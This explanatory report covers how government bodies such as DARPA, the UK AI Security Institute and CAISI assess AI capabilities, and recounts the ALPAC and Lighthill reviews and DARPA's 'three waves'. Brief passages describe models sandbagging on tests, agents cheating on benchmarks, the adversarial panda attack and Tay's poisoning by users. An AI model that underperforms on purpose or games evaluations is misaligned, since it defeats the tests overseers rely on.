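# How government research agencies assess near-term AI capabilities and their limits

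## Which government bodies assess AI, and what do they publish?

Governments assess artificial intelligence (AI) to find out what AI systems can do, where they fail, and how soon either may change. The results help an army decide whether to buy a system, a research agency choose which weakness to fund work on, and a security ministry judge whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

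Five kinds of public body assess AI. Funding agencies pay for research, and advisory panels answer officials' questions. Science services supply evidence to lawmakers, intergovernmental organisations compare countries, and testing institutes run the models themselves.

### The systems under assessment

A narrow system is built for one kind of task. The program that reads number plates at a car park barrier, for example, cannot read a letter. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt. The model behind a chatbot can summarise a lease, translate a recipe and correct a spreadsheet formula.

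A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A model loses the label as newer models surpass it, even if it performs as well as it ever did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model in the autumn of 2026.

An agent is a model that takes a sequence of actions with tools to reach a goal. If a customer asks for a train to Leeds, a chatbot explains how to book one, while an agent opens the booking site, compares the fares and buys the ticket. A mistake by the agent could leave the customer with a ticket for the wrong day.

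General-purpose models are much harder to assess than the narrow systems that preceded them. An assessor can check a number-plate reader by counting its errors on number plates. Nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model may have to do, so the assessor has to choose a sample of tasks, and the verdict depends partly on which tasks are chosen.

### Who the bodies answer to

| Body | Answers to | Access to models | Publishes |
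|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency) | US Department of Defense | Systems that its contractors build or study | Programme descriptions, calls for proposals |
| US National Science Foundation | President and Congress, as an independent agency | Whatever its grant holders use | Calls for proposals, records of grants |
| JASON | The agency that commissions the study | Briefings and existing research | Reports, some of them classified |
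| US National Academies | Their own governing bodies; Congress or an agency usually requests the study | Existing research and expert testimony | Committee reports |
| Joint Research Centre | European Commission | Mainly published results | Technical reports, ratings, indicators |
| OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) | Its member governments | Mainly published results and expert opinion | Comparative reports, scales |
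| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Trend reports, studies, testing software |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce, through the standards agency NIST | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Assessments of models, guidance |

A funding agency assesses AI to decide what to fund next, so its accounts of current systems tend to focus on weaknesses that a new programme might fix. This is sensible for a funder, but anyone who reads such an account as a survey of the whole field may underestimate the field.

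JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who study technical questions for US agencies, usually over a summer. The National Academies, which operate under an 1863 charter from Congress, assemble a committee for each question and send its draft report to outside reviewers. Members of both groups can be blunt because they have careers outside them. But they usually don't run the newest models themselves, and AI changes within months, so a report can be out of date before a committee finishes drafting it.

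The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's in-house science service. Its staff track AI progress through AI Watch, a project that collects data on AI results and rates the maturity of AI technologies. They consider performance on narrow tasks fairly easy to measure, and aim to relate it to more general AI, which is harder. The OECD's analysts have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they need descriptions of AI that officials in dozens of countries can use.

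### The testing institutes

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its then director, Beaumont (2025), linked the change to a more focused remit. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science and technology department that housed the institute and moved it to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025.

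The institute tells developers about weaknesses in time to fix them, and national security bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, use its findings to prepare for attacks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's December 2025 trends report as its first public overview, based on two years of tests in cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The institute also provides its testing software, Inspect, for free, and several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

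No British law requires companies to hand over their models. This became a problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

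The US government dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the first press reports of the request and of its reversal. But de Zoete had written about Mythos 5.1 earlier in September, so the gap in access to that model began sooner. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

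The American institute has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" in the latest name still means AI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave it the old term's existing meaning in US law, as the extracts in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* show. The evaluations that NIST lists appeared under the two earlier names, most of them as CAISI.

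The American center has a broader mandate than its British counterpart, and its roles are in tension because it both examines companies' products and advocates for the companies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff evaluate models for demonstrable risks in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and compare American systems with those of adversaries. They also serve as industry's main contact in government and represent US interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

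The centre gets access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. A test of such a version measures what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from the product on sale.

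The American centre has much less funding than its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year federal loan, and puts British funding at almost six times as much. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, roughly $80 million and just under $90 million.

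CAISI lacks authority even more than money, since nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on its findings. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026, CAISI staff had apparently run tests only days before, and by Transformer's account their results had little influence on the decision. Transformer also notes that the developers' own documents on those models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because developers choose what to list and the agreements allow classified testing, whose results would not appear in those documents.

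In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone there could soften unwelcome findings, while others expect closeness to the President to bring the centre prominence and money. According to Transformer, the centre stopped publishing reports on models in June. But NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so the halt either came late in the month or was not complete. NIST says the centre has also issued guidance, under its new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation. Outsiders now see less of what the centre's staff learn about particular models, but the Associated Press goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

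Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. The bodies' joint forum, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Four kinds of finding

These bodies publish four kinds of findings: classifications, expert judgements, ratings and measured test results. A classification groups systems by how they work, as DARPA does with its three "waves" of AI. Such a scheme is hard to prove wrong, but it goes out of date when engineers build a system that fits two groups. It also misleads readers who assume that every system in a group shares the faults of the examples the author had in mind.

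Experts can assess questions that no test covers, such as whether a line of research has stopped producing progress. But panel members often have similar training and therefore the same blind spots. They may also mistake a current failure for a lasting limit, and their conclusions stay in print after the facts have changed.

To rate a system, an assessor places it on a scale. The best-known scale is the technology readiness level, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation) and which the Joint Research Centre has applied to AI. Ratings are judgments, so two people may rate the same system differently. The rating depends heavily on how broadly the rater defines the job. A program that translates weather bulletins could deserve a 9 at a time when a program to translate any text in any language deserved a 3. The steps on the scale are also unequal in size, so an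 average of several ratings means little.

A measured test result comes from running an AI system and counting its successes, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators can compare systems because each one faces the same tasks and scoring. However, the score covers only a narrow set of tasks, and chance affects it. Suppose a model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, for a score of 80%. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a rival that scores 74% may be just as good. In its guidance document AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

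Other errors push the score in a known direction. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises it. The standard remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks stay private. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST opened a platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data. Agents can also raise their scores by cheating, for instance by finding an answer online when they were meant to work it out. Poor elicitation lowers the score, because a model given clumsy instructions, few tools or too little computing time will not do its best work. Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test, also lowers it. Beaumont's list of the British institute's experiments includes methods for detecting sandbagging.

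A high score also doesn't establish how reliable or robust a system is. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks of a kind it can do. A car that starts on 19 mornings out of 20 can start, but it isn't reliable enough for a surgeon on call. For agents, failures compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them, it completes a 20-step job only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions change, including when somebody attacks the system on purpose. A car that starts every morning in summer may still fail at the first hard frost, or after a neighbour tampers with the battery.

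Testers increasingly report a time horizon as well, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes. The figure holds only for the kinds of task in the test.

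## How did the first official reviews judge AI?

Public bodies in the United States and Britain each ordered a review of AI research that seemed to be falling short of its promises. An American committee reported on machine translation in 1966, and the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the whole field for a British research council in 1972. Both reviews described the AI programs of their day fairly accurately but were less reliable about the future. In 1983 DARPA was more hopeful and began a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. Its planners also knew the weaknesses of existing systems, but they badly underestimated how long fixing them would take.

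### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By 1964 US agencies had paid for about a decade of research on computer translation of foreign texts, chiefly Russian science. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

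The committee defined machine translation as useful output produced without human translation or editing. By that standard, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine. After eight years of work, the Georgetown University project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected version cost more than a human translation and took slightly longer. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM had produced neat sentences about crude oil and TNT, but only from simple or selected text. Ten years later, four systems given a real article on space biology produced worse English than the demonstration had.

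The committee drew on two experiments to measure translation quality. In the first, the American Institutes for Research gave readers Russian papers in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's translation machine, and the same output corrected by an editor. In physics, readers of the raw output were 21% slower than readers of the human translation and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Editing cut the comprehension gap from 29% to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

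John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran the second experiment. He had 18 Harvard undergraduates rate sentences from six translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. The scale ran from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear), and a 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so Carroll advised later evaluators to use a fairly large sample.

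The machine did not save time either, because documents waited in line for editing and assembly. The Air Force unit took an average of 109 days to process a document, while its outside contractors took about 75 days for a document of typical length. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that used specialists working from home, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

To compare costs, ALPAC imagined an agency whose 50 analysts together read 11 million words of Russian a year.

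| Method | Estimated yearly cost | Committee's verdict on quality |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| JPRS | $240,000 | Fair |
| Raw machine output | Just over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

Once readers' time was counted, raw machine output was cheaper than human translation only for documents with few readers. For every 1,000 Russian words, JPRS charged $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63, a difference of $13.97. The committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read, which added 0.08 hours per reader, or 80 cents at $10 an hour. At that rate, 18 readers were enough to cancel the saving, and one agency routinely distributed 175 copies.

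That result is weaker than it looks, because the doubled reading time came from Carroll's experiment, in which the recorded times included the time students spent choosing a rating. If the committee had used the 21% slowdown from the other experiment, the break-even point would have been at 65 readers or more. The committee also claimed that JPRS could do the Air Force unit's work for less than half the price. It seems to have compared a price per 1,000 English words with a cost per 1,000 Russian words, although a Russian text becomes about a third longer in English. With that corrected, JPRS was about 40% cheaper, and the true gap was probably wider because the Air Force figure left out overheads. Neither correction would have made the machine worth its price in 1966.

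The committee also found no shortage of translators that machine translation could relieve. JPRS had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

The committee's advice on funding was more generous than its reputation suggests. It wanted practical work on faster and cheaper human translation, including machine aids, and it wanted agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. Pierce later proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, spread over four or five centres. That was more than the average of about $2 million a year the government had spent on machine translation and closely related subjects over the previous ten years, for a total of about $20 million.

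The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule one out.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, so its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

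Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at a specific job, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both "bridge activity" and "building robots", covered programs that imitated human skills, such as playing chess or stacking blocks on an imaginary table, without doing useful work. His argument depended largely on this classification. If B failed to connect the other two, AI was not one field, and A belonged with engineering and C with biology.

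He judged that B had failed, and named the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of disappointments across AI. This means that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very fast as its problem gets bigger. A program that has *n* options at each step and looks *r* steps ahead faces *n*^*r* paths.

Chess shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so there are 30², or 900, ways for each side to make one move. Three moves each gives 30⁶, or 729 million, and five moves each gives about 590 trillion. A computer that checked a million lines of play per second would need 12 minutes for three moves each and nearly 19 years for five. A machine a thousand times faster could search only about one more move by each side in the same time.

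Programmers cope by using heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a program away from most of the paths. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but pointed out that people had to supply them. In chess, programmers wrote the formula that scored each position, and the computer contributed speed. The best programs played like a good English county club player, and masters beat them easily. He saw the same pattern in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory data because its builders had given it so much knowledge of chemistry. He concluded that programs succeeded in narrow subjects where people had built in detailed knowledge but disappointed as general problem-solvers.

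Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the fullest reply. He argued that B stood for basic research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were already trying to find good heuristics. He also defended robots on practical grounds. When a machine has to take its input from the real world, its builders discover problems that they would otherwise solve for it without noticing, such as how to handle a messy camera image. Sutherland admitted that nobody knew how to make a program invent its own heuristics, but he wrote that nobody could know how soon heuristics might make a large body of knowledge manageable. I think he had the stronger argument on this last point.

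Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh and so had a stake in the outcome, attacked Lighthill's methods. Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions, and he had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot. Michie compared robots to the wind tunnels that aircraft engineers use to test theories. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy noted that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors but no specific papers.

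The other two respondents were more sympathetic to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him but thought it would be disastrous either to stop supporting AI or to give it privileged access to money, because the label covered too mixed a set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value lay in precise, testable models of human thought. He agreed with much of the survey but had some sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research.

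Lighthill's forecast covered 25 years, to about 1997. He expected the field to split, with useful work moving towards engineering or biology and general-purpose robots losing prestige and then funding. He also reported, and evidently shared, the view that no general system would learn from a large body of knowledge before 2000. That view proved correct, as did his account of how computers play chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied on enormous speed and a scoring formula that people had tuned. He was wrong about handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach" for machines. By the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to read handwritten amounts on cheques. He declined to speculate beyond the end of the century, so later general-purpose models do not contradict his forecast.

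### Did the reviews cause the funding falls?

Popular histories often blame these two reviews for the lean years that followed. The case is stronger for ALPAC. The historian John Hutchins has estimated that it effectively ended most research funding for a decade (*Machine Translation*), more than a decade (*Machine Translation over Fifty Years*), or some twenty years (Hutchins 1996). The range of his estimates suggests that recovery was slow and had no clear end.

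In July 1966, before the report was published, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, forwarded Pierce's request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year. He explained that some people at the Academy feared the report, read alone, would end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. The fear was reasonable because cutting full-scale machine translation would leave little other language-processing research. Hutchins points out that it made up most of what agencies then funded in the field.

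But the sponsors were already uneasy about slow progress when they asked for the review. Some work also continued afterward. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, counted the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects. Pangeanic, a translation company, thinks that people exaggerate the report's impact and mentions a project that continued at Wayne State University. ALPAC probably deepened a decline that the sponsors' doubts would have caused anyway, and the agencies cut more than the committee had advised.

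The British case is harder to settle because Lighthill made no costed recommendations and a later overview published with the Lighthill papers gives no spending figures. The overview does describe "a massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Robotics at Edinburgh, the kind of research Lighthill had criticised most, lost its support. The next attempt at a major effort began with a meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of the government's Alvey programme.

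The research council may also have wanted the answer it got. The historian Jon Agar, in *What Is Science For?* (2020), found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer before he wrote his supposedly independent report. Even Sutherland conceded that Britain had little first-class basic research in AI and that the council could not profitably spend a large sum, such as £1 million, immediately. A council with those doubts might well have held back funding without Lighthill's report, though the report made it easier to do so.

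The Lighthill report is an even weaker explanation for the fall in American funding in the 1970s. In 1969, Congress barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without a direct link to a military function. DARPA, the main American funder, then moved towards projects with specific military goals and declined to fund a successor to its speech-recognition programme when that ended in 1976.

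### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983, after Japan announced a national project to build a new generation of computers. DARPA's planners proposed to spend $600 million over the first five years and named three systems for the research to produce. The Army would get a driverless vehicle that could find its way across country, Air Force pilots would get an electronic assistant in the cockpit, and Navy commanders would get a system to help them manage a battle at sea. The planners hoped each project would speed up development of the technology it needed, including faster chips, computer vision and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

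The planners knew that existing expert systems were too slow and that computers could barely interpret a camera image. Their mistake was to set a timetable for the breakthroughs needed to solve these problems.

In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate that the extra spending reached about $1 billion by 1993. They credit the programme with technical successes but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence. The driverless vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace in 1985 and later went faster, but DARPA wound the project down before the vehicle could cross open country reliably. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never entered regular service in a fighter. The Navy had more success, using planning software from the programme at its Pacific Fleet headquarters. DARPA's funding also helped establish parallel computers,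 which split a calculation among many processors.

DARPA's forecast for vehicles was mainly wrong about the date. In 2005, 12 years after Strategic Computing ended, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race DARPA organised.

### What ALPAC's findings could not show about later decades

Machine translation is the clearest example of a sound assessment that later misled people. In his 1972 survey, Lighthill cited ALPAC's conclusion and wrote that nothing since had shaken it. He went further than the committee by doubting that anyone would soon build a translation program versatile enough to sell. According to Hutchins, research revived in the 1980s and the first operational systems appeared. Systems for web pages and email followed, and free translation on a phone is now routine.

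The committee had assumed that demand would stay small. When it learned that requests for one free government service were five times the supply, it refused to count this as a shortage, because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That described the future market well. Once translation cost almost nothing, people began translating messages, menus and web pages that nobody would have paid to have translated.

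The technology also changed. Researchers in the 1960s mostly wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand, but from about 1990 they increasingly had computers learn from large collections of existing translations. That approach was hardly possible when a typist had to key in every document. Typing in the Russian accounted for $4.09 of the $7.63 that machine translation cost per 1,000 words. Victor Yngve of MIT had told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that no one knew when, because a machine would first have to understand the text.

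In the committee's equation, the cost of machine translation is now close to zero, because text usually arrives in digital form and computing costs very little. For common languages and everyday subjects, the output also takes little longer to read than a human translation, so using a machine saves money however many people read it. Diplomatic and literary translation, which ALPAC thought probably unsuitable for machines, still often requires a person.

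The 1966 findings justified not buying the Air Force's machine, but they gave much less support for abandoning the research. The committee had written only about immediate and predictable prospects, and it thought scientists were wise to "press forward undaunted".

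## How does DARPA sort AI into three waves?

In 2016 and 2017, DARPA's leaders sorted AI into three waves. The first wave is handcrafted knowledge, which people write into a program as rules. The second is statistical learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. The third, contextual adaptation, was still a goal. DARPA wanted systems that would work out for themselves how things in the world behave and use that understanding in new situations. Its leaders used the scheme both to describe the state of AI and to argue for funding what was missing.

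### The four abilities

Arati Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, a talk she gave as DARPA's director, defined intelligence as an ability to process information. She divided it into four abilities. Perceiving means taking in rich, complex and subtle information. Learning happens within an environment, abstracting creates new meanings, and reasoning serves to plan and decide. John Launchbury, who ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, gave a longer account in 2017, Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same four abilities. Their descriptions of the waves come to this:

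| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Poor | None | None | Strong, on narrow problems |
| Statistical learning | Strong | Strong | Little or none | Minimal |
| Contextual adaptation (a goal) | Expected | Expected, from few examples | Hoped for | Expected |

Tax software is the standard example of handcrafted knowledge. Accountants and tax lawyers turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a customer's figures. It handles the figures well, but it cannot learn and takes in no information beyond the form. Launchbury put chess programs in the same group, which fits Lighthill's account of how they worked. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee that the cost of writing rules by hand limits where they can be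 used.

Launchbury thought rules were still useful and credited them with the success of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs competed to find weaknesses in software. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recalled in the center's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that no team in that contest used machine learning.

Face and speech recognition systems use statistical learning. These systems learn from examples and perceive well, but Launchbury thought they had very little ability to reason and no new ability to abstract.

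Neither speaker named a test that would show how well a system abstracts or reasons, so the ratings are expert judgements. They also used "abstracting" in different senses. Prabhakar meant creating new meanings, while Launchbury sometimes meant taking knowledge from one level and applying it at another, and sometimes carrying it from one subject to another. A system could do one of these and fail at the others.

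### How a neural network tells two faces apart

Launchbury explained the success of statistical learning with an idea from geometry, the manifold hypothesis. A grey photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high is a list of 10,000 brightness values, so it corresponds to one point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static, and photographs of one person's face fill only a tiny part of the space. When the person turns slightly or the light changes, the brightness values change gradually and the point moves a short way. The photographs of that face therefore lie on a continuous surface, or manifold, and another person's face has its own manifold.

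To tell the two people apart, a program needs a boundary between the manifolds, but they wind around each other. Launchbury drew them on a flat page as interlocking spirals that no straight line can separate. A neural network stretches and squashes the space, one layer at a time, until a simple boundary can separate the manifolds.

Each layer performs the same kind of calculation:

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

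Here *x* is the list of numbers that enters the layer and *h* is the list that leaves it. The table of weights *W* stretches and rotates the space, and *b* shifts it. The function *f* then bends it, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Without this bending, two layers would do no more than one, because *W*₂(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x*, and the spirals would stay interlocked however many layers the network had.

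For example, if category A contains −1 and 1, and category B contains −3 and 3, no single cut-off on the number line separates them, because B lies on both sides of A. But one cell of a network can compute *x* with negatives replaced by zero, another can do the same for −*x*, and the next layer can add the two results. The sum is the number's distance from zero, which is 1 for both members of A and 3 for both members of B, so a cut-off at 2 separates them.

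Nobody works out the weights by hand. They start at random, so the first answers are wrong. The training program measures the error *E* and moves each weight *w* a little in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

The derivative ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as the weight increases, and *η* sets the size of the step. Launchbury spoke of 50,000 or 100,000 repetitions. He also stressed that people do a lot of unseen work to build these models, although others imagine that the models simply "learn things".

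This account explains why a network can recognise a face but can't provide a reason for its answer. Training leaves it with a boundary in a distorted space, and its weights contain no list of features that a person could read. But the account doesn't show that networks can only sort things into categories. The small network above calculated a distance as a step toward its answer, and a larger one can chain many such calculations. Launchbury's low rating for reasoning described the networks of his day and did not follow from the geometry.

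### The evidence DARPA offered

DARPA cited the desert races as evidence that learning from data could succeed where rules had failed. In the 2004 race, no vehicle got further than eight miles. According to Prabhakar, the vehicles followed their satellite waypoints very accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there. Launchbury gave the example of a dark shape in the distance that might be a shadow or a rock. Five vehicles finished in 2005, and both speakers credited probabilistic methods that interpreted the sensor readings and learned the terrain.

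That explanation is plausible, but the races don't prove it, because the teams also had more than a year to improve and test their vehicles, and the course changed. The 2005 vehicles still needed people to supply a route, so their success is better evidence for combining the two approaches than for replacing one with the other.

DARPA used striking mistakes to illustrate the weaknesses of statistical learning. A captioning program described one photograph as "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", a description Launchbury said no human being would ever give. Prabhakar showed the same caption beside an accurate one about a construction worker in an orange safety vest. Launchbury called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

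A program that labels 99% of photographs correctly has an impressive average, but it still makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000, and the average doesn't show whether the label on any one photograph is right. People's mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases, such as a blurred picture or a faint mark on an X-ray, so an employer knows which work a second person should check. The bat caption was worrying because a person could not have guessed that the program would get that photograph wrong.

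In the panda example, an engineer deliberately attacked a vision program by working backwards through its calculations to design a faint pattern to add to a picture of a panda. To a person the picture looked unchanged, but the program labelled it a gibbon with 99% certainty. Changes too small to notice in any single pixel can add up to a large change in the program's score. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights on 10,000 pixels average 0.1 in size, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the most harmful direction shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 10. In Launchbury's geometry, the altered picture sits just off the surface where the training photographs lay, and training had done little to set the boundary there.

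Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a different problem. It learned from people on Twitter, who deliberately sent it offensive messages until it produced its own. Microsoft withdrew it after 24 hours. Launchbury's point was that a system that keeps learning, even one that learns well, is only as good as the data it receives.

These cases prove that the failures were possible but do not show how common they were. Prabhakar and Launchbury gave no error rates for the captioning or vision programs, and a speaker can always pick a program's oddest mistake as an example.

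Launchbury's best evidence for a third wave was a program that learned handwritten characters from one or two examples, where a neural network needed 50,000 or more. The program used a model of how a hand moves across the page. To decide whether an unclear digit was a 4 or a 9, it compared the strokes that would produce each and chose the closer match. But its designers supplied the stroke model, much as the designers of the chemistry program DENDRAL had supplied its knowledge of chemistry. Launchbury expected future systems to learn the structure of such models themselves, which the handwriting program did not demonstrate.

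He also wanted AI systems to explain their answers. When a statistical system labels a picture as a cat, the only explanation available is that "cat" had the highest probability. An ideal third-wave system would also point to the ears, paws and fur.

### What language models changed

A large language model is a statistical system that learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text, and DARPA classified it as statistical. In March 2023, Matt Turek, the deputy director of Launchbury's former office, put ChatGPT in the second wave and said he had seen no successful third-wave system, according to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* (2023).

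Yet language models overcame several of the obstacles that DARPA had cited as reasons for a third wave. Highnam had told the Senate that collecting, labelling and checking training data was prohibitively expensive, but training a model to predict the next word needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. Launchbury wanted machines that could learn from one or two examples. A user can now show a model two invoices in a particular layout and ask for a third in the same style, though the model retains what it learned only within that conversation, because its weights don't change.

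The most direct evidence on abstraction comes from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns one grid of each pair into the other, for example by colouring every shape according to how many holes it has. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored 3% in May 2025, which fitted DARPA's low rating for abstraction, but the best score passed 90% in 2026.

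Part of that rise may reflect practice, because developers can train models on many similar puzzles. The puzzles also resemble one another, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can carry knowledge between subjects. The everyday usefulness of general-purpose models is better evidence of that. ARC-AGI-3, a successor that uses unfamiliar interactive games, is a harder test of adaptation. Still, finding an unstated rule from three examples is a large part of what most people mean by abstraction.

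DARPA's view of AI planning also became outdated quickly. In November 2024, Turek and Kathleen Fisher, the director of his office, briefed researchers on the office's strategy. Their slides, DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), cited a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and claimed that language models memorised arithmetic without learning how to do it. On the risk from rogue agents, the slides said "Saving grace so far: planning is hard". They also listed a sign of change, OpenAI's o1, which had come out two months earlier and worked through problems in writing before it answered.

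Less than two years later, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk by a DARPA programme manager, credited commercial developers with "high levels of agentic autonomy". It listed "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to improve AI systems, as the highlight of two models released in February 2026. This label on a slide is not a measurement, but it suggests that Marge did not consider planning a reliable barrier to AI progress.

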